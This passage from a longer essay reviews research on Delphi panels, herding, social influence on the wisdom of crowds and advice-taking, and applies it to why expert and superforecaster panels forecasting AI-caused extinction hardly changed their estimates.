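If Delphi and plain averaging were equally good, a score of 12 to 2 or better for Delphi would occur less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the studies are independent, which they may not be. Two of the five significant results come from the same research team, and Rowe and Wright suspect that the two papers analyse the same data. Without the duplicate, the score would still favour Delphi by 11 to 2. A greater weakness is that the tally doesn't measure how much accuracy improved, and seven of the twelve "wins" were partial or could have been luck.

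Delphi panels lost accuracy in two studies. In 1973, Gustafson and colleagues found that groups did worse than their own first-round averages on seven of eight items. In 1982, Boje and Murnighan found that panels became less accurate over the rounds on three of four items.

Rowe and Wright also criticize how researchers ran the studies. Most panels consisted of students, the feedback was often a bare mean or median, and many experiments departed from the classical procedure in ways that varied between studies. On a harsh interpretation, they write, the studies "have generally examined different techniques" and so reveal little about Delphi itself. They prefer a milder interpretation, that all these procedures are versions of a loosely specified method. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their 1999 review, argues that there are few validation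 studies and that these often leave out the conditions that matter.

The studies' poor feedback could have made Delphi look worse than it is, but comparing the first round with the last probably makes it look better. A gain between rounds does not show that panellists learned from one another, because people may improve just by thinking again. Rowe and Wright cite two experiments in which a control group answered repeatedly without feedback. In these, feedback was either unnecessary or harmful, which contradicts Dalkey's smaller tests. Rowe and Wright also suggest that panellists who expect others to see their answers may think harder from the beginning, and there is some support for this in *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting*. Established work groups forecast sales in four live tasks, and one of the two greatest improvements over the members' earlier individual forecasts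 appeared in Delphi's first round, before members had seen one another's answers. The other came from picking the member whom the group judged most accurate.

Delphi's advantage over meetings is similar in size and has the same weaknesses. Delphi did better than meetings in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. It showed no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, including those that let people talk before they answer again in private.

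### Holdouts and swingers

The two bodies of evidence are consistent if the people who change their answers are, on average, those whose first answers were less accurate. Dalkey split each group, question by question, into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed theirs. The holdouts' first answers were on the whole more accurate than the swingers' and the whole group's. When the swingers moved toward the group's average, they brought that average closer to the holdouts', and so usually closer to the truth. The panel can improve this way even if no swinger knows the answer, because uncertain people change their answers more easily and are more often wrong.

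Suppose four people estimate 4, 8, 12 and 20. The two in the middle (the holdouts) keep their estimates, and the other two (the swingers) move halfway to the median of 10, to 7 and 15. The holdouts' mean stays at 10, the swingers' mean falls from 12 to 11, and the group's mean falls from 11 to 10.5. If the true value is 9, the squared error of the group's mean drops from 4 to 2.25. If the true value is 13, the same moves raise it from 4 to 6.25, because the swingers had the better average to start with.

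In this example the median stays at 10 because nobody crossed it. Dalkey pointed out that if every panellist simply moved to the median, convergence would be complete but the median would not change. The median can improve only if some people cross from one side of it to the other, and moving toward the median does not take them across it, so any improvement must also have a better-informed source. His data showed signs of one. The whole group was more accurate than its holdouts on 94 questions before feedback and on 125 after it, and drift toward the average alone cannot explain that change.

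Later writers call this account the "theory of errors", and the experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996) supported it. A 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, which Rowe and Wright describe, also supports it. Its panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on questions outside them. One would expect this if a panel needs some members who know enough to keep their estimates, so that the others can move toward them.

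Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, define virtuous opinion change as a change from one opinion to a better one. They argue that researchers should ask what produces it in individuals before asking whether groups beat individuals. In their scheme, the probability that people change their minds depends on the person (for instance, their knowledge or confidence), the situation (such as the size of the majority), the method (such as the kind of feedback), and interactions among these. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) had already used this approach to study forecasters of Australian rules football, in a paper whose title asks whether Delphi increases accuracy "or does it simply induce consensus".

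In their own experiment, Bolger and colleagues replaced the live group with a simpler arrangement in which each participant made a forecast, received other people's opinions and could then revise. They varied the number of opinions and how much those opinions differed. People were least likely to change their minds when they received an intermediate number of opinions, but the number had no effect on how much virtuous change occurred. People therefore revised more often with some numbers of opinions than with others, but their revisions were no better. This counts against judging a panel's success by how much its members change their forecasts.

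### Who should stay put?

The RAND results give no particular reason to think that the AI-risk panellists who kept their forecasts were right to do so. Dalkey's holdouts were mostly people whose answers were already near the group's median, which is probably one reason they were accurate, since a group's median usually beats most of its members. People far from the median were the most likely to move. The AI-risk panellists who stayed put in 2023 were instead at one end or the other of a divided group. FRI had chosen the panellists for their opposed views, so the median of all 22 would probably have fallen in the gap between a camp near 0.1% and a camp near 25%, where few or none had placed themselves.

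A better reason for experts to keep their estimates is that they have information or an argument the others have not answered. Rowe and Wright expect experts to resist changing their estimates unless they can see the value of the feedback. They warn that if panellists have "fundamental bases" for their different forecasts, running more rounds to force agreement would be a mistake. In *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, Wright and Rowe conclude that changes of opinion are most likely to be appropriate when the group is heterogeneous and minority opinion is protected. The 2023 project's group was heterogeneous by design, and its two camps were the same size, so neither could overwhelm the other, which gave minority opinion some protection.

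Panellists must judge for themselves whether they know more than the others, and they are bad at it. Dalkey asked people to rate their own competence on each question, hoping to pick out a more accurate subgroup, and failed every time. The correlation between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.07 in one group to 0.65 in another. A group's average rating did predict the accuracy of its answer, so people could tell hard questions from easy ones but not who among them was good at answering them. Of the other Delphi studies that Rowe and Wright review, two found some value in self-ratings and four found none. In 1983, Larreché and Moinpour got better estimates by averaging only the answers of panellists whom an external measure had identified as expert, but no such measure exists for forecasts of extinction by 2100.

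The mechanism works only if some panellists know less and yield, and in the AI-risk projects almost everyone behaved as a holdout. When nobody moves, the panel ends with the forecast it started with. That does little harm if the forecast was already good, and Dalkey noticed that when a group's first median was very accurate, any change was likely to be for the worse. It does more harm when one side has the better evidence and the other side could have recognised it.

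Dropout also makes convergence harder to interpret. Rowe and Wright note that accuracy should improve if the worst panellists leave, but that those who leave may just be the busiest. The XPT lost a much larger share of its experts than of its superforecasters, so the combined median of both groups would tend to move toward the superforecasters' forecasts even if nobody changed their mind.

### From almanac questions to rare events

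Delphi results on questions about telephones may not carry over to questions about extinction. Dalkey reported that his team's looser trials with short-range forecasts of economic and technological events showed similar patterns of spread, convergence and relative accuracy, but he wanted more controlled exercises to confirm this. He also cited a study by Campbell in which Delphi groups forecast 16 economic indices over a short horizon. They were more accurate than groups using their normal methods on 13 of the indices and less accurate on 2. Both findings are encouraging for ordinary forecasting, but neither involved forecasts decades ahead.

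Two studies reviewed by Rowe and Wright suggest that Delphi's benefits depend on the kind of question. Parenté and colleagues found in 1984 that Delphi rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen. Brockhoff found in 1975 that Delphi groups did better than face-to-face groups on almanac items but worse on forecasting items, although the forecasting items may just have been harder. If these results hold for AI, a panel might gain less from exchanging views on whether humans will go extinct by 2100 than on the date by which AI displaces humans as the main force deciding the future. The 2023 camps' median answers to that second question were four centuries apart.

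On an almanac question, different members of the group know different useful facts. One student may know the population of Africa, and another may know something about how few households there had telephones. Feedback can help the group combine these facts, but it can do little when members have no different facts to share. Rowe and Wright attribute one of the two ties in their tally to the panellists all having the same information, which left Delphi nothing to combine. AI-risk panellists who had read the same background material would be in a similar position, at least in part, and nobody yet has the most relevant facts about powerful future AI systems.

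It is therefore difficult to raise accuracy by giving panelists hard facts, as the 1970 experiment did. Much of what participants in the 2023 project could offer one another was argument about how to weigh evidence they already shared. Dalkey suspected that returns diminish quickly when a panel is "piling opinion on opinion".

He also separated three kinds of material that advisers give to decision-makers: knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it, speculation, which has almost none, and opinion, which lies somewhere in between. His experiments concerned opinion. A forecast of AI-caused extinction draws on some evidence and several untested assumptions, and the two camps would probably disagree about how to classify it. To the extent that it is speculation, a Delphi panel could still narrow the spread of answers, since the pull of the median and the wish to fit in don't require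 evidence. But the pull of the truth does, and without it a narrower spread would not show which camp was closer to being right.

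## When does seeing other people's estimates help a crowd, and when does it cause herding?

People who care only about being right can still herd, copying one another and ignoring good evidence of their own. Economists now call this process an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, both published in 1992, showed how it can happen.

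### How an information cascade starts

Suppose a new treatment has an even chance of working, and a hundred doctors consider it one after another. Each doctor runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, then announces "works" or "doesn't work". The doctors hear all the earlier verdicts but never see one another's test results. When the evidence is evenly balanced, they go with their own test.

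The first doctor has only one test result and gives the verdict it supports, so the second doctor can infer the result. Suppose it is positive. If the second test is positive too, the chance that the treatment works is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, and the second doctor also says "works". If the second test is negative, the two results cancel out and the second doctor says "doesn't work". Either way, later doctors can tell what the second test showed.

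Suppose that the first two doctors both said "works" and that the third doctor's test is negative. Two positive results and one negative leave a 70% chance that the treatment works, so the third doctor says "works" despite the test. A positive test would have led to the same verdict, so the fourth doctor learns nothing from the third doctor's verdict. The fourth doctor therefore also has two inferred positive results and one private test, and says "works" whatever that test shows, as do the other 96.

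Each doctor has reasoned correctly, but the agreement of a hundred doctors depends on only two tests. The first two tests are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. In the remaining 42% of cases they cancel out, and the third doctor is in the same position as the first. The doctors settle on the wrong verdict about 16% of the time (0.09/0.58). A majority vote of all hundred tests would be wrong less than once in ten thousand times.

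This cascade depends on the doctors judging in sequence and giving verdicts that leave out most of what they know. If the third doctor had announced a probability, it would have been 93% after a positive test and 70% after a negative one, so everyone could have worked out the test result. Publishing the test results would also have prevented the cascade.

The AI-risk panels differed in both respects, since participants made their first forecasts privately and gave their revisions as numbers. People who posted early in the online debates may still have had extra influence. But a cascade ends in agreement, and these panels did not reach agreement.

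### What happens when everyone revises at once

People who all revise their estimates at the same time can still herd in a looser sense, by drifting toward one another without learning much. When there is no right answer, it is hard to tell whether this does harm. In one experiment with an artificial music market, almost any song of average quality could become a hit once listeners saw how often others had downloaded it, but popularity was also the only available measure of quality.

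Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, describe that experiment and then report one of their own. They recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich, in groups of 12, and asked six factual questions about Switzerland, such as how long its border with Italy is and how many murders the authorities registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw none of the group's estimates on two of the questions, the group's average on two others, and all twelve estimates on the remaining two. An estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, estimates within 20% and 40% earned less, and agreeing with the others earned nothing.

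When students estimated Switzerland's population density, most guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. The true figure was 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, while the median first guess was 130 and the arithmetic mean was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore represented each crowd by its geometric mean, which was 132 on this question. Across all the questions, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in 77% of cases, compared with 21% for the arithmetic mean.

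When Lorenz and colleagues showed students one another's answers, the spread of estimates fell sharply, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The truth also tended to lie closer to the edge of the group's range. The researchers ranked each group's 12 estimates and gave the group 6 points if the truth fell between the middle two, 5 if it took the middle four to enclose it, and so on down to 0 if the truth lay outside the whole range. Groups that saw others' answers scored about one point lower than groups that didn't. Their members also became more confident than students who answered alone.

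This loss mainly affects people who rely on the group for advice. An official who collected the first-round answers would have received a wide range that probably contained the truth. After the fifth round, the official would have received a narrower range from more confident advisers, with the truth nearer the edge or outside it.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, reanalysed the data and found that the students' own estimates had become more accurate on average. This follows from the error-diversity identity when the spread of estimates falls and the crowd's error stays the same. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted the finding but argued that it didn't remove the danger. A decision-maker who sees somewhat different opinions and high confidence may conclude that the truth lies between those opinions, when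 influence has already moved them all to one side of it. They called this "collective tunnel vision".

Both arguments seem right. A student who wants a good answer should look at the others' answers. Someone who plans to average the answers gains little from letting the students look, and someone who treats the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty will be misled if they have looked. Readers of a panel's report on AI risk usually use its forecasts in one of these last two ways.

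The evidence that the crowd's estimates didn't improve is weaker than the evidence that their spread fell. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) was prompted by the null result, which was surprising given the earlier findings on Delphi. In the doctoral thesis *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), Becker used data from previous experiments to argue that Lorenz's experiment was too small to detect the improvement.

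### Does it matter who has influence?

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) report a much larger experiment in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food, the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a photograph who wore hats. Each person gave three estimates. The experiment had 26 networks of 40 people. In 13 of them everyone had the same number of connections, and in the other 13 one randomly chosen person had many more than the rest. Between rounds, people in the networks saw the average estimate of those they were connected to, but not the shape of the network. The other 320 people, in eight groups, revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

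In the equal networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, about what herding would produce. But the average individual error also fell by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12%, and the error of its mean by 10%. People who revised alone improved by only 3% individually, and their group averages did not improve significantly, so reconsidering alone can't explain the gain.

The mean could improve because the more accurate people moved less, which gave their estimates more weight even though nobody had identified them. Participants with larger initial errors made larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.41. This was partly because they were further from their neighbours' average, but the correlation was still 0.25 after allowing for that. The stronger this pattern was in a network's answers to a question, the more the error of its mean fell. Dalkey's holdouts at RAND behaved similarly.

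In the networks with a central figure, the spread fell by almost as much (42%), but neither the mean nor the median reliably improved. The result depended on the central person's first estimate. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that estimate pulled the group toward the truth, and rose when it pulled the group away. The gap between the central person's estimate and the group's mean closely predicted how the mean moved (a correlation of 0.92). Becker and colleagues had chosen the central people at random, so their influence came entirely from their position.

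*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to influence to improve collective estimates. Tian and colleagues cite research in which selecting people this way made groups much more accurate. This may work less well on a panel where nearly everyone resists. Tian and colleagues also show mathematically that, in general, having accurate people yield less is neither necessary nor sufficient for the crowd to improve, because a stubborn, accurate person with few connections may have little effect on others. The rule is more dependable where everyone has equal weight, and there influence harms the crowd if the accurate people are the ones who yield.

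### What discussion adds

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, let people talk, whereas Lorenz's and Becker's participants exchanged only numbers. A speaker at a live event asked 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to answer each. The participants then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, they answered all eight again individually.

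Navajas and colleagues had complete data from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of the answers agreed on by four groups had about half the error of the average of all 1,400 first answers. When individuals revised their answers, their errors fell by 31%. On the four questions that people hadn't discussed, the crowd's second answers improved by less than 3%.

One group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five people's first answers, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the average of ten people's. Group answers had an advantage only when three or more groups were averaged. Discussion seems to have reduced the bias that people shared, which averaging more first answers could not have done. It also seems to have made estimates more alike within groups but less alike between them. Since the groups' remaining errors differed, averaging several groups cancelled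 part of them. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers.

To test whether the groups reasoned or just had a better way of combining their numbers, Navajas and colleagues simulated seven simple rules, such as taking the median, weighting people by confidence, or following whoever was most resistant to influence. The real groups were more accurate than all seven. The researchers then repeated the experiment in a laboratory with 100 people and asked them how they had reached agreement. Participants gave the highest rating, an average of 7.7 out of 10, to sharing arguments and reasoning together, and the lowest to following the people least willing to change their minds. They may have overrated their own reasoning, but the simulations also suggest that the groups reasoned together.

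This is encouraging for panels that debate, but the separate groups in that auditorium aren't comparable to the two camps in the 2023 AI-risk project. Navajas's groups formed without regard to what people believed, so any differences between them came from their discussions. FRI's camps were already far apart before anyone talked, so the distance between them doesn't show that either had learned anything.

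### Where the crowd starts

A crowd's starting position can explain much of the apparent conflict between these experiments. In *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) simulated people with equal influence, using an early version of Mavrodiev and Schweitzer's model. Influence in this simulation shifts the geometric mean of the crowd's answers but not the arithmetic mean. The first answers were skewed, as in Lorenz's experiment, with many low guesses and a few very high ones. The arithmetic mean of such a crowd is above its geometric mean, so influence moves the geometric mean up, wherever the truth is.

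Mavrodiev and colleagues worked through three cases with the same spread of opinion. The table rescales them so that the geometric mean starts at 100 in each. About two thirds of the first estimates lie between 43 and 234, and the arithmetic mean is about 143. The third column shows what would happen if everyone moved all the way to the arithmetic mean.

| True value | Geometric mean at the start | After complete convergence | Effect of influence |
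|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 100 (146 too low) | 143 (103 too low) | Helps |
| 111 | 100 (11 too low) | 143 (32 too high) | Helps if weak, harms if strong |
| 87 | 100 (13 too high) | 143 (56 too high) | Harms |

In the table, the people and their behaviour stay the same and only the truth changes. The position of the truth may also explain why the crowd's error fell slightly in Lorenz's experiment when students saw the group's average. The geometric mean of first estimates was too low on all six questions, so the higher arithmetic mean pulled it in the right direction. Lorenz and colleagues noticed this and warned that other questions might give a different result.

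Now suppose one person, the leader, has extra influence. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) again uses ω, here for the weight on the leader's first estimate. Say the truth is 100, the crowd's mean is 90, and ω is one third, a value used in the paper's simulations. A leader who says 105 moves the mean to 95, and one who says 70 moves it to about 83. A leader who says 120 moves it to exactly 100, although 120 is a worse estimate than the crowd's. Any leader's estimate between 90 and 150 would improve the mean. If the crowd's mean had started at 100, no leader could have improved it.

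Deliberately choosing a leader whose error will bring the crowd's mean closer to the truth requires knowing the answer. Almaatouq and colleagues therefore ask how often a randomly chosen leader would do so, and find that it depends on the distribution of first estimates. Three small crowds illustrate this, again with a true value of 100 and ω of one third.

| First estimates | Plain mean | Mean with a randomly chosen leader | How often the leader helps |
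|---|---|---|---|
| Nine people say 100, one says 1,100 | 200 | 167, or 500 if the leader is the high guesser | 9 times in 10 |
| Four people say 60, one says 110 | 70 | 67, or 83 if the leader is the high guesser | 1 time in 5 |
| 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 | 100 | Between 93 and 107 | Never |

A leader usually helps in the first crowd because one wild guess has distorted the plain mean, and the leader is probably somebody else. But in the one case in ten when the wild guesser leads, the mean rises to 500. So having a leader usually brings the mean closer to the truth but doubles its average squared error, from 10,000 to 20,000. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how one measures success, and the choice of measure matters a great deal when a large error would be much worse than a small one.

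They also reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups. Groups with more concentrated influence tended to do better when the first estimates had a long tail of high guesses, while groups with more equal influence tended to do better when the estimates were closer to a bell curve. They assume that any interaction makes influence less equal than in a plain average. They treat free discussion as fairly centralised, because talkative or persuasive people gain influence, and Delphi-style exchange as more equal. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) uses this idea to explain why discussion sometimes works better than exchanging numbers and sometimes works worse.

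### Questions that nobody can score for decades

The experimenters could check every answer against a known fact. Their results still apply to AI-risk panels in some respects, but we can't tell from them whether the panels' forecasts would have been better if panelists had revised them more.

Becker's crowds improved because the people who were most wrong moved most. We can't easily use this pattern to infer who was wrong in 2023, because whether one group moved more than the other depends on the scale. In percentage points, the concerned group moved far more than the skeptics. But each median moved by a fifth of its starting value, so the two groups moved equally on a proportional scale. There is no obvious reason to prefer either scale.

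The models have a similar limitation, because their results depend on where the truth is. Researchers can at least see the shape of the first forecasts without knowing the answer, and forecasts of extinction are certainly skewed. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that groups could use records of similar past tasks to decide how to distribute influence. That would work for sales forecasts, but AI-risk panels have no such records. Almaatouq and colleagues also studied only one kind of task, estimating a quantity that has an objective value and can't be negative. Giving a probability for an event that will happen once or not at all may be different.

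*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports an anonymous, Delphi-like experiment in which the group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. A hard question isn't tricky if people know that they don't know the answer. Most of the learning came from participants willing to say they were undecided. The 2023 project had recruited people with firm views, so it probably had few such participants.

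The two camps would probably agree that AI extinction is a tricky question but disagree about why. Skeptics could say that a long theoretical argument sounds more convincing than it should, and concerned forecasters could say the same of the assumption that the world changes slowly. If either camp is right, more discussion could have made the panel's forecasts worse by spreading a convincing mistake.

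Lorenz's findings about range and confidence carry over more easily, because they describe how a group can become more certain without becoming more accurate. If the 2023 panel had converged on 5%, readers would have had good reason to ask whether the participants had found better evidence or had just seen one another's numbers. The project instead produced two medians, which are of little use to anyone who wants a single figure but let readers see the disagreement.

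Lorenz and colleagues presumed that herding would be even stronger on questions with no predetermined correct answer, such as predictions about climate change. The AI-risk panelists hardly changed their forecasts, which is some evidence against this. Lorenz and colleagues also found that social influence did less harm when people were more confident in their answers, which fits the AI-risk panels better. But people can be confident because they know a lot or because they are stubborn.

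## What is the case that refusing to move is a failure?

In judge-advisor experiments, psychologists ask people to estimate a quantity unrelated to AI, show them someone else's estimate, and let them revise their own. People usually move less than they should. If the AI-risk panellists shared this habit, not changing their minds was at least partly a mistake.

### How much weight people give to advice

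Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discounted both good and poor advice relative to their own opinions, though they could tell the two apart. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. He asked 30 undergraduates for the dates of 15 events from the last 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each of their answers beside another student's, which a computer had picked at random from a pool of 50, and could revise their own. They earned a small bonus for each final answer with a smaller error than average.

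Yaniv defined the weight of advice as the distance a person moves divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, sees the advice 1830 and settles on 1885 has moved 20 of a possible 75 years, a weight of 0.27. That was also the average weight in the experiment, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. Their advisers were also students, whose answers were slightly more accurate than the participants' own. Using the correct dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. That weight would have moved the Suez answer to 1872, three years from the correct date of 1869.

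The students still gained a good deal from the advice. Their average error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8, and adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Suppose two people are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and one who ignores the other has an expected squared error of 100. Giving the other person's estimate a weight of 0.27 lowers that error to about 61, and the ideal weight of 0.5 lowers it to 50. Most of the benefit therefore comes from moving a little, and people who barely move lose the most.

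Yaniv's result is typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 37% of the way toward the advice when they had no particular reason to think it good or bad, 32% when the description of the adviser suggested the advice was poor, and 48% when it suggested the advice was good.

These averages combine different habits. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick reported in 2009 that people in their four experiments picked one of the two estimates nearly half the time and averaged them only about a fifth of the time. Picking is a good strategy when one person is much more accurate and it is obvious which. If the errors are independent and neither person is biased, averaging beats the better estimate unless the worse one has more than three times its error variance.

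Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. If that were the whole explanation, the AI-risk panels should have discounted less, since their members spent weeks or months exchanging reasons. Other experiments suggest there are other causes. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's, although they had the same feedback about past accuracy in both cases. The paper concludes that neither unequal access to reasons nor a flattering view of oneself adequately explains this. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants received feedback after every trial and still trusted themselves too much, missing on average 13% of the accuracy they could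 have gained.

Giving too little weight to other people's estimates hurts accuracy more when there are more advisers. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe earlier work in which people gave the opinions of others about the same total weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. If someone keeps 70% of the weight for their own estimate, their expected squared error is 1.16 times the minimum with one equally good, independent adviser, and about 4.5 times the minimum with eight.

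### How little the AI-risk panellists moved

We can apply Yaniv's measure roughly to the 2023 project by treating each camp's median as one person. The concerned median moved 5 percentage points across a gap of 24.9, a weight of 0.20. The skeptic median moved 0.02 points, a weight of less than 0.001. If we measure distance in ratios instead, which may be fairer to the skeptics, the weights are about 0.04 for the concerned camp and 0.03 for the skeptics. Even these figures overstate the debate's influence, because many participants attributed their updates to something else.

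There is reason to think that at least one camp moved too little. If two people's errors are independent and neither person is biased, the best weight for each to give the other's estimate depends on their relative accuracy, and the two weights add up to one. If one person's estimate deserves 10% of the weight, the other's deserves 90%, and two people who both knew this would finish at the same number. The weights the 2023 camps gave each other add up to only about 0.2 on one scale and 0.07 on the other. Either the skeptics or the concerned participants may have been right to ignore the other camp, but under these assumptions they can't both have been right.

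The camps would have disputed this argument's assumptions, since each thought the other's estimates were systematically too high or too low. It is also often unclear how much weight people ought to give advice, and the thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that this is true of many of the experiments themselves. But uncertainty about which side was more accurate is a reason for both to move somewhat.

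Yaniv's other experiments make the panellists' behaviour less surprising, though not necessarily more reasonable. He gave 48 students advice that was near, fairly far from or very far from their own answers. The more knowledgeable half gave the advice less weight the further it was from their own answers (0.33, 0.27 and 0.17). The less knowledgeable half gave it weights between 0.44 and 0.53, with no clear pattern. The 2023 participants had studied the subject, and their advice came from people whose median forecast was 250 times higher or lower than their own side's. For both reasons, one would expect them to discount it heavily.

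Advice also helped Yaniv's more knowledgeable students less, reducing their error by 6%, compared with 27% for the others. So a panellist who really did know more would not have lost much by keeping their forecast. But Yaniv identified the knowledgeable students from their actual errors, and nobody can do that with forecasts for 2100.

Stubbornness mainly harms individual panellists, since the panel's mean would have been the same if they had moved equally toward each other. The harm still matters, because panellists advise governments, give away money and choose careers based on their own forecasts.

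### Karger and colleagues' explanation

The two sides of the XPT did not move each other, which Karger and colleagues say would be puzzling if the participants had been Bayesians, people who revise a probability according to how strongly new evidence favours one conclusion over another. Even weak evidence should visibly change a Bayesian's forecast. If the superforecasters had regarded the experts' alarm as three times as likely to arise in a world heading for AI extinction as in any other world, their median forecast would have risen from 0.38% to about 1.1%.

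The participants' refusal to move is less puzzling, they argue, if the participants were boundedly rational, meaning that they had limited time and attention and relied on shortcuts. Such people tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. The prospect of being proved wrong in public restrains them, but less so when the event is far off, and a forecast for 2100 will almost certainly never embarrass the person who made it.

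They report two supporting findings. The strongest proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how much long-range AI risk other people would forecast.

Fear of embarrassment would produce this pattern of near and distant forecasts, but an honest forecaster with no such fear could produce it too. Someone who expected AI to displace humans in the 2040s, as the median concerned participant did in 2023, would see little danger before 2030 and a great deal by 2100.

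Evidence from both projects suggests that the disagreement was about the longer run. According to a passage from the XPT report reprinted by Astral Codex Ten, the groups differed little or not at all on three questions about how well AI would do on benchmark tests by 2030. In the same passage, the median superforecaster's estimate of AI-caused extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1% on the assumption that human-level AI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' low forecasts therefore did not come mainly from doubting that such AI would arrive. In the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would bring the camps together. One of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

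If the two sides' honest beliefs lead to almost the same predictions up to 2030, results before then will do little to show that either side is wrong. That makes it hard to separate bias from conviction, because short-range forecasts can't show whether people hold their views for good reasons or poor ones.

The overestimates seem to be better evidence of a mistake, because the participants knew that FRI was paying for accurate predictions of what others would say. Someone who wrongly thinks that most people share their worry will also see less reason to reconsider it, so they could keep their opinion without being stubborn.

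But a sensible person uses their own opinion as a clue to what others think, especially when they know little else about them. Many of the XPT's experts also belonged to a community in which concern about AI is common, so the people they knew would have been a misleading sample. Forecasts also can't go below zero, so when most people answer under 1%, there is much more room to overestimate their answers than to underestimate them, at least in percentage points.

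The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. That might mean that people who judge others' views well also judge risk well. But most of the people who finished the tournament were superforecasters, whose forecasts were low, so a typical superforecaster who assumed that everyone agreed with them would have predicted others' views well, while a worried expert who assumed the same would have done badly.

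Both of Karger and colleagues' findings concern the people most worried about AI. A fair test of the explanation would also check whether the most skeptical participants' distant forecasts were unusually low compared with their near ones, and whether they underestimated how worried others were. The skeptics were also forecasting without feedback to correct them, and they have less to fear from it. If humanity reaches 2100, people will probably think that those who said 25% were alarmists, and nobody will be able to show that 0.1% was too low.

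Other results are consistent with bias on either side. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear threats. This could reflect a general pessimism or optimism that precedes any evidence, or a considered belief about how fragile civilisation is. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. FRI thinks this is more likely because a change of mind among people they trust would signal surprising news than because they want to fit in. Still, it is striking that participants would have given so much weight to their peers' opinions when their opponents' opinions had so little effect.

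FRI's best reply to the charge of bias is that the 2023 participants could summarise each other's arguments well. This is stronger evidence against misunderstanding than against confirmation bias, because a person can state an argument accurately and still examine it more harshly than one they like.

### Did they argue enough?

Another explanation is that many participants in the XPT never argued properly about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, wrote in an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten that persuasion had been "spread too thinly over 59 questions". The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 questions assigned to them and encouraged them to look at others. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

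McCluskey also doubted how much the experts knew. He noticed nobody with substantial knowledge of machine learning among those he dealt with, though he met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was more of the hype that had come to nothing before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, they came to think that the problem might be solvable. He suspected that they had similar objections that never came up.

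This anecdote shows how slow the work was. One exchange removed one obstacle, and the person's forecast might depend on half a dozen. If that was typical, we can infer little from the unchanged forecasts about whether people would have changed their minds after hearing the whole case.

Another participant, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, said that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and that it was barely better than a discussion among ordinary internet users. One member believed that humans couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. This was one group among many, and people annoyed by the tournament may have been more likely to comment on it. But the most active participants hardly changed their minds either, so low participation can't fully explain why forecasts moved so little.

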